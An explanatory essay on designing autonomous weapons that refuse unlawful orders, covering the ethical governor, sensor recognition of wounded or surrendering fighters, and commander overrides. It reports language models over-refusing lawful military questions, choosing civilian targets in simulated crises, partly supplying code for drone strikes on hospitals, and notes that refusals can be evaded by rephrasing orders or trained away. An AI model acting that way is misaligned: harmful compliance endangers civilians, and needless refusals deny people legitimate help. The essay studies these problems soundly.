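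That reply leaves out some of what would be lost if weapons replaced soldiers. A soldier may balk at something that no manual mentions, but a refusal rule covers only the wrongs its drafters thought of. In one of Walzer's examples, a soldier spared an enemy who was running along half-dressed. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a weapon built to refuse only unlawful orders would have fired.

The experts now working in Geneva could propose an international requirement to install a refusal rule, which might lead some governments to include one they would otherwise leave out. The requirement would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could show them a drone that refuses to fire on the wounded, then load different software into it the next day.

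## How could a weapon be built to refuse?

Any refusal rule needs software that can stop a shot the rest of the weapon is about to take. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan designed their ethical governor to do this, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Later designers have narrowed the idea or made it easier to check. Chatbot companies have trained their models to refuse requests without writing a rule for each case.

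### The ethical governor step by step

The governor sits between the control software, which proposes actions such as attacking a particular target, and the hardware that carries them out. The control software doesn't need any legal rules built in. In the prototype, it proposed attacking every enemy it had identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

The governor then collects evidence about the target. The sensors classify the target, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, with a figure for how certain the classification is. People decide before the mission how much certainty an attack requires. An "evidence generator" combines the sensor data with maps and mission details to produce a list of short statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It makes a new list each time the control software proposes an attack.

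Next, the governor retrieves its stored rules, which are either prohibitions (when the weapon must not fire) or obligations (when it must). Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term store and apply on every mission. A short-term store holds the current rules of engagement, which can include both prohibitions and obligations.

The governor checks these rules in a fixed order. If the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty, the governor checks all the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any applies. If none applies, it checks the obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one requires it. An attack that passes both checks goes to a component that searches for the weapon and release point likely to do the least collateral damage. This component can stop the attack if the damage would be too great for the target's importance.

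The "lethality permitter", a gate between the control software and the weapon, blocks a rejected attack by replacing it with the "null response". In the prototype, this meant that the aircraft carried on with its mission. The governor's alert includes the rule that caused the block, so that a commander or the planning software can try something else.

The central test fits on one line. Let F₁ to Fₘ stand for the prohibitions, each of which is true when its conditions are met, and let O₁ to Oₙ stand for the obligations. The weapon may fire only if the following is true:

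(¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The weapon can fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. A weapon with no obligations can therefore never fire, and no obligation can override a prohibition.

### The Apache case in the governor

The law-of-war prohibitions that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan gave as examples protect hospitals and cultural property. A prohibition for a wounded man could follow the same format:

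| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Law of war |
| Brief description | Ban on attacking an incapacitated person |
| Full description | Nobody may attack a person whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself, as long as he abstains from hostile acts |
| Status | Active |
| Logical form | TargetIncapacitated AND NOT TargetCommittingHostileAct |

"TargetWounded" would be a simpler condition, but it would make the weapon refuse to fire on a man with a shattered leg who is still shooting. This sample also leaves out Article 41's condition about escape, so it protects a man who can't defend himself even if he is crawling away.

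Suppose an autonomous weapon had been above the truck instead of the Apache, and its sensors had established that the man could not defend himself and was doing nothing hostile. The governor would receive "Hit him" as an obligation to attack any target the commander designates. That obligation is true, because the commander has designated the man. But the prohibition is also true, which makes the first bracket false. The whole expression is therefore false, and the weapon holds its fire. If a general repeated the order, or the rules of engagement required attacks on all bomb-layers, the second bracket would contain more true statements, but the weapon would still hold its fire because the first bracket would still be false.

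A designer who used scores instead could not guarantee this. If shooting a helpless man lost the weapon 100 points and obeying an order gained it 60, a second order would make it fire. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) warns of a similar risk in systems that choose actions by numerical rewards, where the reward for a mission goal may outweigh the reward for ethical behaviour. The governor does weigh a target's importance against collateral damage. In its sample settings, a target at the highest of five levels of importance justifies even high collateral damage. The law on incidental harm requires that weighing, but the ban on attacking a disabled man has to go in the first bracket.

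The algorithm also has a branch for people who are out of the fight. When a prohibition has blocked an attack, the governor checks whether the target is someone it identified earlier who has since surrendered or been wounded. If so, it changes his status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it withholds fire, reports the problem and looks for another plan. The notification lets the commander deal with the man lawfully. The change of status should also help him if the next order is to hit the truck, because the governor would count him in its estimate of collateral damage. If no friendly forces are close enough to collect him, the weapon still must not fire.

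But the published algorithm reaches this branch only after a prohibition has applied. Without a stored prohibition on attacking disabled people, the governor would find no violation, move on to the obligations and fire at the wounded man on the commander's order. The branch also equates "wounded" with "neutralized", which is legally wrong for the man with the shattered leg.

The real Apache case is harder than the example above, because the pilot reported only that the man was wounded. If the governor treats any statement missing from its list as false, "TargetIncapacitated" is false, the prohibition does not apply and the weapon obeys, so a lack of evidence counts in favour of firing. A more cautious designer could add a prohibition on attacking anyone who appears to be wounded unless the sensors show that he can still fight. That rule would have saved the man in the video if he was helpless,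 but it would also cause more mistaken refusals elsewhere. The number would depend on how well sensors can recognise incapacity, which is a separate and difficult question.

### What the prototype showed

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan ran the governor in a simulator, on an imaginary uncrewed aircraft carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one of the two scenarios they described, the aircraft found enemy troops attending a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack, so the governor searched for a point from which to release the bomb and found one that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed someone in the taxi.

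Neither scenario included a wounded man or a commander who ordered a prohibited attack. The figures for the weapons' effects were hypothetical. The work also rested on what the three researchers called a "major assumption", that a machine could identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle. They believed that this would eventually be possible. Their demonstration showed that software can apply rules of this kind correctly when its information is correct. It did not test a fielded weapon or show how often a real one would refuse when it should.

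### A weapon that only blocks the worst

The governor has to determine whether an attack is justified as well as whether anything forbids it, which is difficult for a machine. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, proposed a more modest design that they call "minimally just". It leaves the decision to attack with people and adds a system that blocks only plainly forbidden attacks, such as those on a vehicle marked with a red cross or on someone who is clearly surrendering. In the formula, their design keeps a short version of the first bracket and drops the second.

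A short list is easier to build, test and explain to a commander than a full account of the law of war. It could also go into non-autonomous weapons. For example, a person might choose a missile's target, but the missile's camera might detect a red cross on the roof in the last seconds of flight. The system can only prevent attacks, so it fits the argument for withholding fire better than the governor does.

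Whether a wounded man is protected, however, depends on what goes on the list. "Do not attack someone who cannot defend himself" is as plain a rule as any in the law of war, so in principle it belongs there. But a camera can look for the standard shape of a red cross, and raised hands are at least a recognisable posture, whereas an unconscious man may look much like one taking cover. If the designers included only what their sensors could reliably recognise, the list might not cover the man beside the truck.

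### Mission orders that a machine can check

The governor intervenes when the weapon is about to fire, whereas Brutzman and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, try to catch problems before launch. They write a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area or identifying a vessel. Each goal ends when it succeeds, when it fails beyond recovery, or when the robot detects that continuing would break an ethical rule. They call this last outcome a "constraint" transition, and it has its own arrow to another goal.

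A commander who plans a strike on bomb-layers in this format must therefore decide in advance what the weapon will do if one of them is lying helpless. The arrow for that case might lead to a goal such as reporting the man's position and moving away. A constraint can also require the weapon to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

Software then translates the chart into a formal language. According to Brutzman and colleagues, a computer can use this translation to prove that the vehicles assigned to a mission are capable of achieving its goals, and that they will comply with the constraints however they carry out the mission. A commander could thus learn that a plan was defective in time to change it. He can also read the chart himself, which matters if a court later holds him responsible for it.

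These proofs are about the plan, and they hold only if the robot has the abilities listed in it. Each vehicle's description includes a list of the constraints it "can identify". If somebody enters "person hors de combat" on that list, the proof succeeds even if the vehicle's cameras can't recognise such a person. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent breach. The 2009 prototype relied on the same assumption.

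Mathematics also limits what such checks can prove. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an untrustworthy engineer who delivers software for a railway switch, with its complete source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train into a group of workers. One choice is always right, and the robot has all the information it needs, but they prove that no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

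Their proof depends on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a program could always predict whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could use it to write a second program that obtains the prediction about itself, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

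A governor can still do its job despite this result, because comparing a finite list of statements with a finite list of rules always ends. But no inspector could have a program that correctly approves or rejects every possible weapon's software. Engineers can avoid the problem by limiting what they write. Brutzman and colleagues at first restricted loops in their missions and now allow loops with a time limit. They also gave up one programming language because some of its proofs might have been undecidable. A state that wanted others to trust its refusal rule would have to accept similar limits on its software.

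### Scoring a weapon's readiness

Arkin has since turned to measuring whether a weapon is ready for use. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method they are developing with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They simulate many variations of a type of mission and observe what the weapon does in each. The resulting score combines the mission's ethical difficulty, the weapon's capabilities on paper and its behaviour in the simulations.

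The score has a number for legal compliance and, where appropriate, a letter for ethical conduct beyond what the law requires. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. One letter is for honour, and a weapon might earn it by breaking off a lawful but dishonourable attack. That could cover Walzer's half-dressed soldier, whom a rule against unlawful attacks does not protect.

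Arkin, Wagner and colleagues report no results yet, and their worked example is the convoy scenario from 2009. Running many variations is a clear advance on two demonstrations, because it could show how often a weapon fires on a casualty who is half hidden or in poor light. But a single score for legal compliance could hide this, since a weapon that was excellent at avoiding hospitals and poor at recognising wounded men might still score well. Anyone using the score to judge a refusal rule would need separate results for wounded men.

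### Refusals that a model has learned

In all these designs, a person writes down what the weapon must not do. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to refuse through training, without any code written to block attacks on the wounded. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, then adjust it using examples and ratings of good and bad answers, including refusals of harmful requests.

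These models are already part of military targeting, even though a person or another system does the firing. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) says that the United States used them in its war with Iran to identify and prioritise targets. A model that refused at that stage could stop an unlawful attack before any weapon received the order.

The most direct test of such refusals had encouraging results. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) sent eight language models 322 open requests for help in breaking the law of war, based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. One was a question about whether "we" could flog prisoners to deter others. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, o3-mini 99 per cent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet just under 99 per cent.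 Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 95 per cent, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 about 93 per cent, and Mistral Large 89 per cent.

These figures have several limitations. The prompts averaged two per rule, so very few can have concerned people hors de combat. Each prompt was a single question that made the illegality obvious, and the models did worse when a request was technical. When one prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles at them, some models objected but still supplied part of the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect record, but it initially answered only 66 per cent of the harmless prompts. That rose to 94 per cent after Mavi and colleagues added a standard instruction summarising what the law forbids. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a 2025 paper on designing AI to obey the law, describes refusals of this kind as encouraging but fragile.

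Models behave differently when they have to choose targets themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for states in 90 multi-turn simulated crises. All three models chose civilian targets, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged about three and a half civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini just under one. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. GPT-4o had refused almost every unlawful request that Mavi and colleagues put to it directly, but nobody in the simulations told the models that a target was unlawful. Drinkall tested publicly available models and did not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

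*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Each model had to recommend a course of action in a situation with legal constraints, such as an enemy using human shields. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of cases and refused to answer 8 per cent of the scenarios. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more, 18 per cent, but complied slightly less often, at 88.5 per cent. The models from the three leading American companies refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. The refusals seem to have depended more on how sensitive the subject was than on whether an act was unlawful.

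Li and colleagues conclude that refusal and compliance are "completely decoupled", which overstates their results. The three smallest models refused least, at 1.5 per cent or below, and also complied least, at 31 to 38.5 per cent. Three of the nine models also served as judges, so the exact scores may be unreliable, but the gap between the large and small models is too wide for that to explain. The gap matters for weapons because a drone with no radio link has to run its software on board, where only a small model is likely to fit. On a laptop, the small models took about 30 seconds per decision against a target of five. Compressing them made them faster, but usually still too slow, and cut one model's compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

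Models also refuse many lawful requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic, legitimate questions that US Army veterans had written to be likely to trigger a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. FitzGerald and his colleagues work for a company that makes military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much, and they chose the questions for that purpose. On the more ordinary questions about military rules in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), outright refusals were rare, and most models answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Answering such questions correctly evidently does not ensure that a model will apply the rules when it picks targets. FitzGerald and his colleagues also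 showed that developers can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse, so a state that didn't want refusals could get rid of many of them.

None of these tests resembles the Apache case, in which a commander orders an immediate attack on one man and the machine can use only its sensors to assess how badly he is hurt. Shoker and Dorsey point out that the standard tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war. They also argue that static tests reveal little about how a system will work under time pressure and within a chain of command, and that evaluators should test the model together with its operators, data and commanders.

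### A tendency and a block

A model trained to refuse unlawful orders tends to refuse them but may not always do so, because the wording of an order affects which learned patterns the model uses to answer. A commander who gets a refusal can rephrase the order, for example by leaving out the word "wounded" or describing the man as a target that still needs neutralising. A model that refused 99 per cent of unlawful orders would still carry out about ten in every thousand, and nobody could predict which ones.

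A coded prohibition does not vary in this way. If "TargetIncapacitated" is true and "TargetCommittingHostileAct" is false, the governor blocks the attack however the commander phrases the order, because the test does not include the phrasing. It will do so every time, unless the software has a fault or somebody changes it.

The designer removed uncertainty from the governor's rule, but the evidence the governor relies on is still uncertain. That evidence comes from a recognition system, which today is usually a trained model with error rates of its own. If the system correctly recognises 95 out of 100 incapacitated men, the governor will consistently protect those 95 and allow attacks on the other five.

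The two methods could work together. A governor that reads only true-or-false statements cannot interpret an instruction such as "leave nobody alive", but a language model probably would recognise it as a denial of quarter. A designer could treat the model's objection as one more prohibition in the first bracket, which could not cancel any of the others. If the model missed an unlawful order, the coded rules would still apply. But if it objected to lawful orders as often as some models did in FitzGerald and colleagues' test, commanders would soon want a way to switch it off.

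## Can a weapon tell that a fighter is out of the fight?

A prohibition coded into the weapon can protect a wounded man only if the software classifies him correctly. For the man beside the truck, the software would have to determine whether his wounds had left him unable to defend himself and whether he was doing anything hostile. If he could still fight but wanted to stop, it would also have to recognise his surrender. A camera may show a missing leg or raised hands, but it can't show directly why a man is lying still. Most published tests deal with injuries, because rescuers want machines that can find casualties.

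### What sensors can pick up

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Pennsylvania that checks for many of the signs a medic would. A drone finds people with a colour camera by day and a thermal camera at night, and wheeled robots then drive up to each person. The robots estimate heart rate and breathing with radar and cameras, partly from slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. They also play instructions to the casualty through a speaker and record any reply with a microphone.

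These measurements need a close, steady view. Each vital-sign reading takes ten to fifteen seconds of data and starts only when an operator signals that the robot is in position. Such readings are harder to take from a drone overhead. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, explain that camera movement can hide the small movements of a chest. A circling aircraft can more easily detect a body's warmth, shape, posture and movement, and perhaps heavy bleeding.

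Those signs can mean different things in different situations. A man lying still may be incapacitated, but he may also be taking cover from fire or waiting in ambush. A man who is moving may be writhing in pain and unable to fight. A rifle a metre away may be within a wounded man's reach, but not if his back is broken. Someone who had watched the previous minute would know more, for instance that the man fell when a shell landed and hasn't moved since. A weapon that arrives later doesn't have that information unless somebody sends it.

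### What the triage contests found

The best public evidence comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest for robots that find and assess casualties. In the first round, in 2024, robots could approach to within a metre and had 20 to 30 minutes to assess everyone, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. Rusiecki and his colleagues, most at Carnegie Mellon University, entered three four-legged robots and two drones and came fourth of eleven teams. They published results for 20 casualties, played by volunteers and lifelike manikins, some under debris or inside vehicles.

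The system got 53 per cent of the findings right. It was correct about severe bleeding in 12 of the 20 cases, about whether the eyes were open in 8, about movement in 8 and about speech in 7. It failed to locate one of the casualties. A weapon that failed to detect a man would not aim at him, but it would also leave him out of its estimate of who else might die in a strike on the truck.

Even these figures overstate what the sensors detected. The system used a Bayesian network, a program that links findings by probability and so can estimate a missing one from the rest. If a casualty had a head wound, for example, the network put the chance that his eyes were closed at 70 per cent. The team chose such probabilities after interviewing three experts in emergency medicine. Without the network, the system got only 14 per cent of the findings right. The detectors produced no assessment of anyone's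 movement, so the network inferred all eight correct answers from other signs. That is acceptable for a medic, who will examine the casualty anyway, but if a weapon wrongly inferred that a man could move normally, he might be killed.

Later rounds were harder, and DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists a night ambush among the 2025 scenarios. Teams gained points for correct findings and lost them for wrong ones. The event totals ranged from zero to 728, but they only rank the teams and do not give an error rate. A University of Maryland team won the final in November 2026 (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Its drones and robot dogs sent their findings to human responders' tablets, so the responders could then go to the people in greatest need.

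Triage robots also assess how badly a person is hurt, which is different from the legal question of whether he is out of the fight. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a drone system that sorts battlefield injuries into low, mild and severe. A severely wounded man may still be firing, and a concussed man may be unconscious with no visible injury. Medics can send help to both based on a rough category, but a weapon has to detect which of them can still fight.

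### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 people are lying still after a battle. Of these, 150 are disabled and the other 50 are fighters who are hiding or waiting. A detector flags 90 per cent of the disabled people as disabled and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others. The weapon will not fire on anyone the detector has flagged. All these numbers are invented.

The detector spares 135 disabled people and 10 active fighters, which leaves 55 people open to attack. Of these, 40 are lawful targets and 15 are disabled. So although the detector recognises nine in ten disabled people, 27 per cent of the people it leaves open to attack are not lawful targets.

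Designers can change this by raising or lowering the threshold, the amount of evidence the detector needs before it flags someone as disabled. The table shows the original setting and two others, also invented.

| Evidence needed to flag someone | Disabled people spared (of 150) | Active fighters spared (of 50) | Left open to attack | Disabled people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 147 | 25 | 28 | 3 (11%) |
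| Moderate | 135 | 10 | 55 | 15 (27%) |
| Strong | 105 | 3 | 92 | 45 (49%) |

If the detector is set to require little evidence that a person is disabled, only three disabled people remain exposed to attack, but the weapon also holds fire on half the active fighters. Requiring strong evidence cuts the number of active fighters wrongly spared to three but leaves 45 disabled people exposed. No setting removes both errors, and only better evidence can reduce both. That evidence might come from a better sensor, a closer look or a longer wait.

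The result also depends on how many of the people in the field are disabled. If 50 of the 200 were disabled and 150 were active, the detector at its moderate setting would leave 125 people open to attack, of whom five, or 4 per cent, would be disabled. The same weapon, with the same software, could therefore attack few disabled people in an ambush but many after a bombardment. Readers could not see this difference in a test report that gave only the 90 per cent figure.

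How many mistakes are acceptable is a moral question. In *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow set out three possible standards for recognising surrender, without choosing between them. They apply equally well to recognising wounds. A weapon might have to match what soldiers actually achieve, match what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. The first standard seems too low, because some soldiers never look for signs of surrender or injury, and Article 41 already holds an attacker to what he should have recognised. Requiring near-perfection would rule out almost any weapon used near casualties. The second standard fits the law best, but applying it requires knowing how often careful soldiers make mistakes in the same conditions, which would be hard to measure.

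### Recognising surrender

Sparrow argued that surrender is harder for a machine to recognise than a tank or a uniform, because it depends on what a person intends. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to know this, and to make it so plain that ignoring him would be unreasonable. The signals vary by country and type of unit. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on the vehicle, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. People are good at working out what others intend, but Sparrow thought it would be extremely hard for a machine to come close.

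Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military technology, replied in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a fighter who wants to surrender is responsible for making that clear. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so attackers do not have to work out what a fighter is thinking. Raised hands and white flags are visible patterns, and Wood claims that machines can recognise them reliably.

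Wood is right about the legal test. A weapon doesn't need a theory of mind to hold fire on a man with empty, raised hands. But he gives little evidence that weapons can recognise surrender reliably. He relies on South Korean sentry guns that, he says in a footnote, "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. People also surrender clearly in ways that no designer listed. A man with a broken arm may raise only the other one, and a man in a cellar may call out in a language the software doesn't process. Wood and Sparrow even disagree about how a pilot can surrender. Wood says he can waggle his wings, whereas Sparrow says there is no widely agreed way.

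Sparrow considered giving troops an electronic beacon that would signal surrender to any autonomous weapon. He thought this might work for ships and armoured vehicles but not for insurgents, who could hardly give one to every fighter. If armies came to treat the beacon as the only valid signal, soldiers who had lost theirs could not surrender to a machine. The beacon also would not protect an unconscious soldier, who could not switch it on.

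Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to uncrewed machines. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its operators dropped him written instructions, and he followed the drone to Ukrainian lines. In a later case reported by The Decoder, soldiers surrendered to ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present, which suggests that all the soldiers holding a position can surrender this way.

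Neither case shows that software recognised a surrender. At Bakhmut, people watched the video, understood the gestures and called off the attack, and people may have been controlling the ground robots too. A soldier who raises his hands to a drone is appealing to whoever is watching. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for an operator, so nobody would have been watching, and a soldier trying to surrender to one would have had no way to know that.

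Most drones cannot take a prisoner. Sparrow noted that if no crewed unit is near enough to capture him, a man who has surrendered to a machine may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. He worried that armies would then suspect that every surrender to a machine was a trick.

### Helpless against a machine

Goodman read the words "in the power of" in Article 41 broadly enough to protect some fighters who were neither wounded nor surrendering. Umbrello and Wood (2021) defended a similar reading in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*. They imagined a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an isolated Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and apparently no radio. They argued that these men, although healthy and armed, are out of the fight as long as they neither attack nor try to escape.

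The answer changes if infantry are walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis are still just as outmatched, but they can now kill someone, so they are lawful targets. Umbrello and Wood concluded that the test is whether a man is powerless to harm his enemy, not whether he can defend himself. They applied this test to an autonomous Reaper, a large American attack drone, on its way to strike an insurgent leader. If it passes over armed fighters who cannot hit it or anyone else, those fighters are arguably protected. The fighters lose that protection if the Reaper is escorting American commandos through the same hills.

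This idea is attractive because it takes into account whether killing someone would achieve anything, but it is hard to reconcile with how armies fight. On the usual view, they may bomb a supply train far from the front, even if the soldiers on board can't shoot back. Umbrello and Wood admitted that they had no direct answer to this objection. They replied only that the law already treats some similar cases differently, such as unconscious and sleeping soldiers. That doesn't show how the law should treat the soldiers on the train. They also accepted that reasonable people would disagree about the platoon.

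Wood has since rejected the broader reading of Article 41. In a footnote to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he says that no enemy is defenceless unless he is detained or incapacitated. An unarmed man can still kill, and outgunned soldiers can choose to fight on even if they are certain to die. This narrower reading is closer to what states accept. It is also easier for a weapon to apply, because the software would not need to calculate whether each fighter could harm anyone in the area.

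The earlier argument still matters for some wounded men. A casualty with a pistol and two broken legs is no danger to an armoured robot, but he could kill a medic who bends over him, so whether he can "defend himself" may depend on who is approaching. Umbrello and Wood concluded that no single setting would suit every weapon and that commanders must be able to adjust how each one classifies the enemy. That flexibility is risky here, since the commander who can adjust the classification may be the one giving the unlawful order. A refusal rule can avoid most of this difficulty by covering the clearest cases, such as an unconscious man, who is helpless whoever approaches him.

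### Should such weapons attack people at all?

The ICRC would avoid much of the recognition problem by ruling out human targets. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It argues for this on ethical grounds and because the prohibition would help protect civilians and fighters who are out of the fight. Other autonomous weapons would face limits, for instance on where and how long they operate, and might be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

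Wounded soldiers would still be at risk, because they may be inside a targeted tank or lying beside it. Sparrow made a similar point about an older proposal to let robots attack only the enemy's weapons, since a shot powerful enough to disable a gun can easily kill its crew. But the ICRC's rule would make it unlawful to send an autonomous weapon to hunt individual soldiers across a field of casualties, where the errors in the invented example would do the most harm.

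Wood thinks that such a general ban rests on a misunderstanding of the law. Like the US Defense Department, he holds that the duty to attack only lawful targets binds people, not their equipment. In his main example, an enemy command centre contains soldiers and up to ten civilian workers. A bomb would kill them all. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and the commander may even have a duty to use it instead.

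The comparison is persuasive for the command centre, where the alternative kills everyone, but less so for a field of wounded men, where the alternative may be to stop firing. Wood's argument also depends on the claim that the commander is attacking a building, so that a cleaner shot by the drone is an incidental casualty even though the drone aimed at her. By the same reasoning, a commander who sent a drone to clear a trench could say he was attacking the trench while the drone shot the wounded one after another. A commander who says "Hit him" cannot use that defence, because he has ordered an attack on a person.

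For wounded fighters, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg. Under it, a court judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and look at him before they fire, so the law requires more of them than of a pilot strafing the same trench. Wood infers that an autonomous weapon's distance and sensors affect what its users must recognise.

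This is fair to a pilot, who has to work with the view he has, but somebody chose the autonomous weapon's sensors. If poor cameras lowered the standard, an army could gain more freedom to kill the wounded by fitting cheaper ones. Wood recognises this danger and says that a system's limitations restrict where its users may use it, rather than excusing them. He also accepts that an autonomous weapon arguably needs at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight. The exception is a weapon used in a way that meets this demand by default, such as a single strike that cannot be repeated against the people it has wounded.

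Sparrow also distinguished weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". Someone who fires a torpedo at a ship has usually just checked the target, and if the crew surrender while the torpedo is running, their deaths are tragic but not a crime. A weapon on a long leash, which searches a wide area for hours, may attack people nobody has looked at. Sparrow was undecided about whether that could be acceptable if the risk to surrendered enemies was low enough. The risk to the wounded grows with every shot the weapon fires, because its earlier shots produce casualties. The Apache's crew faced this situation after their first attack, and it will arise often with a weapon that stays overhead.

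### Feigned wounds

A rule that spares people who look incapacitated gives able fighters a reason to fake it. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting his trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. Its examples include feigning surrender and feigning incapacity from wounds. A fighter who plays dead only to stay alive does not commit perfidy, because he does not intend to attack anyone who spares him.

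This prohibition was written for human opponents and gives a drone little protection. If a fighter lies still until a drone comes close and then shoots it down, he has not killed, injured or captured anybody, so the wording of Article 37 does not seem to cover what he did. Sparrow expected fighters to exploit weapons that could not recognise such tricks. They could surrender whenever one threatened them and start fighting again once it moved on. If the weapon kept no recording, perhaps nobody would ever find out.

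An army that expected this deception might want to require stronger evidence before its weapons spare anyone. In the invented example, requiring strong rather than moderate evidence stops the weapon from sparing seven active fighters, but it also exposes another 30 disabled people to attack. The deception would therefore mostly harm people who really were disabled but could not prove it.

Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. That seems right, but the reasons have to concern those particular people. If a man has just used a white flag to lure a patrol into the open, the enemy has a reason to doubt him the next time he raises one, but this is not a reason to doubt that a stranger lying in the next field is wounded, even if he wears the same uniform. Shooting everyone who appears wounded would also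 encourage the genuinely wounded to keep firing for as long as they could.

A machine can usually wait, as Arkin and his colleagues argued, because a trick may destroy only equipment. The decision is harder when soldiers or medics are walking towards the casualty to collect him, because a hidden grenade would kill them. A weapon covering them has good reason to act quickly, but it can warn them to stay back, keep its aim on the man, and fire if he reaches for something. It might also order him to show his hands, much as the Pennsylvania team's robots speak to casualties. If he obeyed, that would be useful evidence that he was surrendering, but silence would prove very little because he might be unconscious.

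### When the order says that he is wounded

In the Apache case, the pilot said the man was hurt, and the order came immediately afterwards. A weapon that received both messages would already have information that triage robots have difficulty getting from a metre away.

A wounded fighter may still be able to fight, so the weapon would have to check whether he was fighting. This is a narrower task than diagnosing his injuries. Wood suggests that software can often tell whether someone is armed and where he is pointing his weapon, and a muzzle flash is easier to detect than a concussion. The software would still make mistakes, as Wood's example of the mop shows, and a man behind a truck may be holding something no camera can see.

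A designer could therefore program the weapon to hold fire once anyone in the chain of command had described the target as wounded, unless its sensors found positive evidence that he was fighting or reaching for a weapon. The software would have to store the pilot's report and link it to the later order, since the order "Hit him" doesn't include the wound. A commander could evade the rule by never using the word "wounded". If he mistakenly called a healthy fighter wounded, the fighter would be spared until he raised his rifle.

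Movement alone would not be enough for the weapon to fire on the man beside the truck. It would need to detect what he was moving towards or what was in his hands.

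## Should commanders be able to override a refusal?

A weapon that holds fire on the man beside the truck may be wrong about him. A soldier on the ground might see a pistol that the overhead camera can't, and need the weapon to fire at once. But a commander might also know that the man is helpless and want him dead anyway. An override lets a person change the weapon's decision, and either the soldier or the commander could use one to make the weapon fire. Whether to build one depends largely on whether a designer can help the soldier without also helping the commander.

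### The two-key override

In the 2009 report that used the Apache case, Arkin and colleagues described an override that lets an operator stop a shot the ethical governor has permitted or release one it has forbidden.

A single person can stop a shot instantly from the console, without reading an explanation first. Arkin later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that this control was like "a big red button".

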